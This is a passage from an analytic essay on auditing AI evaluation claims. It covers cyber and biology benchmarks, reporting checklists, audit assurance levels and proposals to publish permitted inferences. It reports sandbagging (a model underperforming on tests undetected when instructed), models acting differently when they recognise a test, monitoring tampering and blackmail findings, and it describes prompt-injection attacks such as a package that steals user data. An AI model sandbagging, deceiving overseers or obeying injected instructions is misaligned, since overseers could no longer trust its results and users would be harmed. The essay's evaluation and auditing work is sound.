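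The evidence for a leap in exploiting vulnerabilities is good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as capable as GPT-5.5, rather than with the stronger version that Anthropic gave to its partners. Others had relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum. Recording the exact model version, as in the second step of the procedure, would have prevented the first mistake.

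Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, so it looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 organisations had recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some or all of this increase could come from more searching, which makes it weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim than it looks. Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model to search their software, and if the organisations searched 3.6 times as hard with a tool no better than the old one, they could get the same increase as in May.

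Epoch AI also considered curl, widely used and heavily checked software whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything Mythos Preview would have found. That seems too strong, because after so much searching, curl may have had so few vulnerabilities left that a far better tool and a slightly better one would both have found almost nothing.

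Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding vulnerabilities is unclear and probably lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious. Under the five steps, the evidence supports the claim about exploiting vulnerabilities, but it supports the claim about finding them only if that claim is narrowed to those advantages. A direct test would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and budget, then compare how many real vulnerabilities each finds.

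A single grade for the whole sentence would have misled readers, because "supported" would have endorsed the weaker half and "unsupported" would have encouraged people to dismiss a real advance in the ability to attack software.

### Strong scores without an explanation

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, reviewed what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about dangerous capabilities. He found that the companies reported that their models scored well on biology and hacking tests but mostly didn't explain why those results indicated safety. OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model. It said the first was close to saturated, and o3 matched or beat the human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to help novices make known biological threats, without saying what score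 would have changed that conclusion.

Stein-Perlman also argued that poor elicitation made the published scores too low. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for one of its models on a set of AI research tasks, but METR had already got 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind's score on another test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman said these were selected examples, because the companies published too little for a systematic comparison.

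One reader defended the companies' high thresholds by arguing that existing tests don't require a model to remember much over a long project or to learn as it goes, so a model could beat experts on them and still be of little use in practice. The argument is plausible, and a developer could have used it to connect its results to its conclusions, though it would also make low scores less reassuring. Another reader objected that someone has to decide what counts as a good evaluation. That is fair, but Stein-Perlman mainly asks companies to explain how they interpret their own results, which they can do whatever standard they use.

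### What the STREAM checklist covers

Stein-Perlman's review depended on one person's judgement. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a more systematic method, a checklist for how developers report chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, the comparison with people and the interpretation of the results. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test. A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for giving at least the minimum information, and otherwise nothing.

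*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts separately graded every criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then discussed the grades, voted in the few cases where they still disagreed, and sent the results to the companies for comment. Only one analyst did the first round for Gemini, for lack of time.

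Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, but no single report came close to that number. The best-documented test in the o3 report met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the three included an example question, full details of elicitation, or a description of concrete results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Stein-Perlman had complained about the last of these omissions.

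Reed and colleagues also show how missing details can change what readers conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts took a harder version of one test, which makes Gemini look better by comparison on that test.

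In its o3 report, OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which each question has one right answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which a model must select all the right answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed a recommendation that came out after its report, but a reader of that report could easily have concluded that o3 knew no more virology than o1.

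All three reports came out before the checklist, so the grades show how companies reported results in spring 2025, not whether they ignored a standard. The Astra card suggests some progress, since it gives a numerical threshold for each of its Critical biology tests and explains, at least briefly, how OpenAI chose it.

McCaslin and colleagues say that the STREAM checklist covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluations themselves or "any resulting risk interpretations". Suppose the company with the 40 biology tasks published everything: its prompts, the single attempt at each task, a sample question, its experts' scores, and a statement that it would have changed its mind if the model had solved 39 of the 40. The company could get full marks on STREAM and still have no good reason to call the model "below the threshold", though an auditor would have the information needed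 to grade that claim as unsupported.

Conversely, a developer might run an excellent test but score badly because it reports almost nothing about the test. STREAM therefore helps most with the second and fourth steps of an audit, finding the result and listing the evidence. The grade requires a separate judgement about whether that evidence is good enough.

### Results that nobody else can rerun

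Reuel and colleagues examined reporting on a much larger scale, using a public tool they built that gathers results from leaderboards, standardised records of test runs and contributions from other researchers, and automatically flags missing information. Of 50,461 entries, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a way of scoring, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. About 94% didn't give the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and about 96% didn't give the maximum output length.

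The 96.5% figure describes the record that most readers can easily consult, not the share of results that are wrong. A missing temperature makes a score harder to reproduce, but the temperature may have had little effect on the score. Some of the missing information may also be in an original paper but left off the leaderboard. The figure covers AI benchmarks in general, most of which have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities.

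Developers and independent evaluators had both reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the independent evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations, so readers usually can't compare a developer's score with anyone else's. Where different organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. That threshold doesn't account for chance, and two careful organisations could easily differ by that much on a short test. Still, disagreement in about half of the cases is a good reason for an auditor to check how a score was obtained before interpreting it.

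### How access limits an auditor's conclusion

All of these audits relied mainly on public information. An auditor who reads only what a developer publishes can show that a claim goes further than the published evidence, but can't tell whether the developer kept better evidence private or left out worse evidence. Suppose a model usually fails a safety test, but has a 20% chance of passing on any one run. A company that runs the test five times has about a 67% chance of getting at least one pass, and if it publishes only a passing run, readers of the system card won't know about the others.

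*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. An audit's level depends on what the auditors could see and for how long.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model and some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
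| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, partial access to the workings of models, interviews with staff | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
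| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for what they can't see. At AAL-2, they rely mostly on evidence they gather themselves, so they can detect a company that publishes only its favourable results. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Their very uncertain estimates are that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more.

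The audit of the SHP2 claim falls short of AAL-1 because it uses only the system card. The card gives a reason to want a more thorough audit, since OpenAI found that Astra could do badly on evaluations without being detected when instructed to. This isn't evidence that Astra held back on the biology tests, where nobody is known to have told it to, but a reader can't check whether it did. Auditors at AAL-2 could rerun the test, confirm which version of the model took it, and look for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity.

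Deeper access can reveal problems that outsiders would miss, as it did when METR read the private version of Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" statement. But auditors who see confidential material usually can't publish all of it, so readers have to trust the auditor instead of the developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. They also want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire when those no longer hold, since a company can change its model or its filters within days of an audit.

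The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not feasible yet. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if companies, governments and philanthropists soon invested heavily in the technology. Until then, an auditor can't grade any claim "supported" if it depends on ruling out determined deception by the developer.

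## Writing the permitted inferences beside the result

Auditors usually get to a claim after other people have repeated it. An evaluator can act sooner by publishing, next to the result, the conclusions it supports and the wrong ones that readers are likely to draw. Under Standard 1.3, people who publish psychological tests should do roughly this. Several groups have proposed formats for AI, which differ in whether the author has to write down the mistaken conclusions, the evidence behind each claim, the assumptions, or the conditions under which the evaluators worked.

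### A table of forbidden inferences

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, take the most literal approach by printing a table that gives an "allowed output" and a "forbidden inference" for each kind of result. They test a method for finding faults in an automated system from summaries of its behaviour. The system is a simulation with 24 parts and three levels of demand, so the results are not evidence about any leading AI model. The table below restates theirs in plainer words.

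| Question | What they may report | Inference they forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Did the planned test run correctly? | Executed, or not executed | The study was a scientific success |
| Is the upper bound on false alarms about healthy parts 20% or less? | "Safety confirmed", or not confirmed | False alarms are below 5% |
| Where was there enough data to test? | Counts, rates and margins of error | Coverage passed a mark that someone chose afterwards |
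| Which measure best predicts whether the method finds a fault? | Pass, fail or "not estimable" for each hypothesis | One verdict covers the whole study |
| Has the monitor asked for new reference data? | The state of the alarm and the refresh | The alarm has found a fault |

Without the warning about alarms, most readers would mistake responses to a real change in demand for false alarms. Zhu and Chang ran a monitor on 45 batches of fault-free data. The monitor was trained on normal data from the middle level of demand. It raised no alarms in the 15 batches from that level, but it raised alarms in 29 of the 30 batches from the other two levels. It was responding to the change in demand, as its designers intended. Counting those responses as false alarms would give a misleading rate of 64% across all 45 batches.

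The row about safety is less successful. The method raised no false alarms about the 20 parts that had enough data, so the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 13.9%. Zhu and Chang report "SAFETY CONFIRMED" because this is under the 20% limit they had set in advance. Someone who sees only that label will take it to mean far more than "probably fewer than one false alarm per seven healthy parts". The forbidden inference is there to correct the label, but they could have changed the label itself to "false-alarm limit met".

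Zhu and Chang fixed the table before running the final experiment, so they couldn't adjust the warnings to suit the results. They also recommend publishing every case that the method did not score. In their study, 18 of the 72 combinations of part and demand level lacked enough data, so a report on only the other 54 would have omitted a quarter of them. They warn that people could copy their thresholds into a new field without checking them, and that passing a safety test of this kind may create false assurance.

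### An inventory of claims

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, require authors to submit a claim inventory. The inventory would list each safety claim in a paper with its scope, the material needed to check it, how much of that material the authors will share, and the main uncertainties.

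A claim belongs in the inventory if a paper uses it to argue for a release decision, to place a model above or below a threshold, or to show that protections are adequate. A benchmark score alone does not qualify. But any paper that reports a test for certain dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks autonomously, is covered whatever the result. Otherwise, authors could avoid the inventory by not drawing a conclusion.

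Each claim also needs a scope statement that specifies the model version, whether the test was offline or in live use, which tools and monitoring were running, and what could make the result differ in deployment. The strength of the claim then depends on who can examine the evidence.

| Tier | When it applies | Who can check the evidence | What the claim may support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publishing would not materially raise the risk of harm | Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
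| Controlled | Publishing would be risky, but confidential review is possible | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | Nobody outside | Background only, never "below threshold" or a case for release |

The restricted tier is the most original part of the proposal. At present, a company can withhold its evidence and still make as strong a claim as it likes. Under this rule, a company that withheld its evidence would have to make a weaker claim. Anthropic's private evidence about the speed of its research would probably count as controlled, because METR read it. If no outsider had read it, Anthropic could have mentioned that the evidence existed but not used it to support a threshold claim.

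Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented paper. According to its title, refusal training kept a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons below a critical threshold. An imaginary panel reads the 2,400 secret prompts and finds the threshold claim adequately supported, with three caveats. The grading model disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample, nobody tested the model with agent tools, and nobody checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

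The scope statement shows another problem that the panel doesn't mention. The testers had relaxed the model's refusals and switched off its other safeguards. A low score under those conditions is evidence that the model lacks the ability, so it can't show that refusal training caused the low score. One claim in the example also mistakenly uses "reduces" to describe training that raised a refusal rate from 71% to 94%. Filling in a form makes such mistakes easier to find, but somebody still has to read it critically.

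The larger limitation is that companies mostly justify releases in system cards, which no conference reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review and would accept some rules to get it. That is plausible for research papers, but a company can release a model without publishing a paper. For system cards, the requirement to include a claim inventory would have to come from the law, customers or the company's own policy.

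### Declaring the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes regulation requiring developers that rely on evaluations to publish a list of the assumptions behind them and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications. If an assumption isn't justified, nobody should infer anything about the model's abilities beyond what the specific tests showed.

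Their list for existing models makes the same points as their earlier work on failed tasks, and they add seven assumptions about future models. Developers often look for a precursor, a weaker ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop when they find it. This works only if the precursor comes first and the gap is wide enough for a test to fall inside it. Suppose a company tests its models after every fourfold increase in training compute. If the dangerous ability needs only twice as much compute as the precursor, one tested model can have neither ability and the next can have both.

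Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody can robustly justify the assumption about the gap. They also propose that development of high-risk systems should not continue unless experts judge the assumptions very likely to hold. Together, these positions would stop much development immediately, so the proposal is a strict licensing rule as well as a disclosure rule. A government that rejected the licensing rule could still require the list.

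A list of assumptions would probably help an expert with a new question more than a list of mistaken conclusions, because the expert can check whether each assumption holds in the new case. The list of mistaken conclusions would be more useful to a journalist, who may not realise that "we assume that elicitation was adequate" makes the headline "model can't help build weapons" doubtful. A good statement therefore needs both lists.

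### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of outside evaluators. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the non-profit founded and chairs the forum, which published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. The standard's full title refers to "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations, and most of the duties it sets concern how evaluators work.

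SecureBio, which helped write the standard, describes how it complies. It discloses which versions of a model it could use and with what tools, and reports when its access was too limited to judge something. It doesn't accept payment that depends on its findings. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't use redactions to hide a poor result. SecureBio also states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

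The duty closest to stating permitted inferences is to disclose enough detail for readers to interpret the results properly, which leaves the interpretation to them. One of SecureBio's own practices is to publish a report alongside the company's when it can, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out a gap in the standard. Its checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. In METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, the answer was no, although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this elsewhere, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures, but the checklist alone would have misled readers because its question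 was too narrow, the same fault as in "less than a factor of 2".

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September, asks companies to let evaluators who work inside them keep full editorial control. It also asks companies to encourage these evaluators to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. A statement of permitted inferences should include such disagreements, so that readers see both views when the developer thinks a result supports a claim and the evaluator doesn't.

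### A statement for the Auto Mode result

Anthropic's article on Auto Mode includes one good warning about what readers can infer from a result. In a separate exercise with Apollo Research, the classifier missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks, and the company wrote that this figure "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic". In October, when Anthropic extended Auto Mode to most of its other apps, it added a note that the data applied only to Claude Code.

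Readers got less help with the zero for prompt injection. The article does disclose that Trajectory Labs built the browser tools for the test, and that the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. A fuller statement might read:

> Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks, ten times each, against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Auto Mode, and none succeeded. The attacks hid instructions in material that the model would read, and were tuned to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The testers used Claude Code version 2.1.205, set the models to high effort and supplied their own browser tools. The result supports the conclusions that these attacks did not carry over from Opus 4.7 to the three newer models in Auto Mode, and that the average success rate on new scenarios from the same source is probably below about 4%. These conclusions assume that the 72 scenarios are separate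 designs and fairly represent what their source could produce, that the graders caught every successful attack, and that the models would have behaved the same way outside a test. The result does not support several other conclusions that readers may draw. It does not show that Claude Code is now immune to prompt injection, because attackers can tune their attacks to the current models, or that fewer than 4% of real attacks will succeed, because real attackers choose the attacks that work. It does not show that Auto Mode stopped the attacks, because very few succeeded even without it, or that Auto Mode blocks dangerous actions in general, because it failed to block 11% of dangerous commands in a separate study. It also does not show that OpenAI's Codex is less safe today, because although more attacks succeeded against Codex (42 of 720 in its Auto-review mode), OpenAI has since updated that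 mode. This statement lapses if Anthropic changes the models or the classifier, if someone finds an error in the grading, or if anyone applies the result to a product other than Claude Code. A successful attack tuned to the current system would not contradict it.

The last sentence matters because Rehberger soon published a successful attack on Opus 5 in Auto Mode. Readers who had this statement could have seen at once why both results were possible. The statement no longer applies to anyone using Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2.

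People do draw conclusions like the ones listed. Besides the remarks by Anthropic's staff, one example is The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, which concerned a different result of zero successful attacks, in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent, the upper bound on the success rate is about 2.3%. The article also reports a broader test by Gray Swan, in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. "May have" makes the headline defensible, and the article notes that the zero depends on Auto Mode. But a 2% success rate is hard to reconcile with a solved problem if attackers can broaden their methods.

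Zero out of 720 is an impressive result, and the statement puts it at the top. Anthropic might still object that the statement is harsher than the evidence deserves. But the supported claims are stronger than "zero attacks succeeded" alone, because readers who know that the attacks came from an older model learn something about how well such attacks transfer.

### What the UK government said its report did not show

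Governments sometimes publish the limits of a result too. In its December 2025 press release on AISI's trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government warned that the report did not forecast the future or provide "an assessment of real-world AI risks today". It added that the results came from controlled tests.

The note is better than a general remark about uncertainty because it warns against two specific inferences. Readers will naturally extend the report's rising trends into the future, and many people treat a measure of ability as a measure of risk.

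It doesn't cover the mistakes readers are likely to make with the rest of the press release. The UK government describes a "roughly 40-fold improvement" in safeguards and "huge strides", but the figure comes from comparing two models on certain kinds of malicious request. The government also states that no model in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but it doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't work out what rate of such behaviour the result rules out.

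The note is also near the end, after the headline findings and quotations from a minister and AISI's chief technology officer. A journalist could write a story from the top half without seeing the note.

### Whether stated limits change what readers conclude

The best evidence on this comes from medicine rather than AI. In a randomised trial published in 2014, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues had 300 clinicians each read the abstract of a cancer trial whose main result was not statistically significant. Half read an abstract with spin, meaning wording that makes a treatment look better than the result justifies, and half read a version without it.

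The clinicians then rated the treatment's benefit from 0 to 10. The average was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, a difference of 0.71 points (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35). So wording influenced even trained readers, though perhaps only slightly. The spin also made them more interested in reading the full article, which gives authors a reason to keep it.

Adding an accurate statement of limits could have a smaller effect than removing misleading words, which is what Boutron's team did, because the addition may leave a misleading headline in place. Researchers at Cardiff University have studied something closer to adding such a statement.

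In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues examined 462 press releases on health research from British universities and 668 news stories based on them. When the press release exaggerated a claim about cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. This doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because some studies may be easier for anyone to exaggerate.

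Rachel Adams and colleagues, also from the Cardiff group, reported a randomised trial of 312 press releases in 2019. They assigned each release to have an explicit caveat about cause and effect, a headline and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, both changes, or neither. Of the news stories from releases assigned a caveat, 15% included one, compared with 10% of the rest, a difference that could have been due to chance. Press offices had also started adding caution to releases in the other groups, which made an effect harder to detect.

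When the researchers compared releases by what they actually contained, almost no stories carried a caveat if the release had none. If the release had one, 20% of stories carried a caveat and the other 80% left it out. This comparison is no longer randomised, so other differences between the releases may explain part of the gap.

News stories repeated the main claims more often. When the claims in a release matched the evidence, 67% of the claims in the news did too, compared with 39% when they didn't. This comparison has the same weakness, and the randomised comparison showed almost no difference (62% and 60%). Still, the first comparison suggests that evaluators should start by correcting the sentence journalists are most likely to copy. For Auto Mode, that sentence might be "No attack tuned to an older Claude model succeeded against three newer ones". A journalist who copied it would pass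 on the most important limit without having to include a caveat.

The trial found little sign that careful wording reduces news coverage, a possible worry for companies. Of the releases assigned a caveat, 53% got into the news, compared with 56% of the others. Another Cardiff experiment, by Lewis Bott and colleagues, found that caveats in science news made readers see the research as more tentative without making them less interested. But readers who notice that a finding is tentative may still not know which conclusion to avoid.

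Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with readers of AI evaluations, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give one group of officials, journalists and engineers the Auto Mode result alone, a second group the result with the statement, and a third only the corrected headline, then ask each group which of ten claims the result supports. The result should support some of the ten, because a statement that made readers reject every claim would also be a failure.

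If 60% of people who saw only the result agreed that Claude Code was now immune to prompt injection, a trial with about 175 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45% among those who also saw the permitted inferences. AISI or a university could run this trial for a small fraction of the cost of evaluating a model. Until someone does, the case for written inferences rests partly on a guess about readers, though the inferences would still give auditors something definite to check.

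### Objections to the proposal

If warnings are required, companies could paste the same cautious paragraph under every result, and readers would learn to skip it. For example, the UK government's remark that its results came from controlled tests would be true of nearly every evaluation. An editor can catch such boilerplate by moving a warning to a different evaluation and checking whether it still makes sense. The sentence about Opus 4.7 would make no sense anywhere else. Zhu and Chang suggest pairing each headline claim with its nearest unsupported case, which also forces authors to be specific.

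Readers tire of even specific warnings if there are too many. The list of five mistaken readings for Auto Mode is probably as long as most people will read, and an evaluator with room for only two should keep the ones about immunity and real attacks.

The work also takes time. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a full claim inventory could take several hours for a paper, and that confidential review would take a panel 40 to 60 hours. A system card may report dozens of results. If each statement took three hours to write, 60 results would take 180 hours, or more than a month of one person's work, while the company is trying to release a model.

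A company can reduce this work by writing full statements only for results that it uses to justify a decision, as Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for their inventory. AISI reports that France's national evaluation institute similarly recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out how relevant a result is to a decision. An evaluator should also already know most of what goes into a statement, such as which version of the model was tested and why the tasks bear on the threat. If the evaluator doesn't know these things, that is a more serious problem than the paperwork.

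People could also use the statements selectively. A company might attach many caveats to an alarming result and none to a reassuring one, and its critics could do the reverse. Someone who dislikes Anthropic's blackmail study could dismiss it entirely by quoting the accurate warning that it doesn't show how often models blackmail people.

The best protection is to write the statement before the test, with one version for each likely outcome. Before Trajectory Labs started testing, Anthropic could have written down what zero successes would mean and what a 30% success rate would mean. If it would have discounted a 30% rate because the attacks were artificial, it would have had to list that as a weakness of a zero result too. Publishing the supported claims as prominently as the unsupported ones makes it harder for critics to quote selectively, since readers can see what they left out. But a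 company that writes its own statement can still omit the most damaging interpretation, so auditors should check the statement for omissions as well as errors.

A harder objection is that no evaluator can foresee every use, so even a longer list would leave some out. An insurer might use the Auto Mode result to set the price of a policy against cyberattacks, although the result doesn't measure how often customers are attacked or how much each attack would cost. Standard 1.4 addresses this by making anyone who puts a result to a new use responsible for justifying that use, and they can start with the published assumptions. From these, the insurer could see that the attacks weren't tuned to the current system and ask for a test in which they were.

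Evaluators can also foresee more gaps by showing a draft to a few sceptical outsiders, which would probably improve most statements. The day after Anthropic published its result, Willison asked for more independent confirmation and described an attack that he doubted Auto Mode could stop. In that attack, an ordinary-looking software package tells the agent to fetch some files with a second package, which steals the user's data.

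Finally, some details are too dangerous to publish, and a list of what a test didn't cover could show attackers where to look. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes transparency the default and asks evaluators to disclose enough for readers to assess an evaluation's quality and limits clearly. Evaluators can usually describe those limits in general terms, without details that might reveal a lot, such as the exact laboratory step at which the model's help was untested. They can give the detailed version to a confidential panel and publish the general one, with a note on whether the missing details would change the conclusion. Barnett and Thiergart likewise exempt assumptions that would be unsafe to publish, but would still have experts review them.

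Suppose a company has excellent evidence that its model can't help anyone make a new pathogen, but no outsider can see the evidence. Under the restricted tier, the company couldn't use it to claim that the model is below the threshold, so the public would lose a true and reassuring claim. But readers can't distinguish this company from one whose secret evidence is poor, so they would have had no good reason to believe the claim anyway. The company can still use the evidence when deciding whether to release the model.
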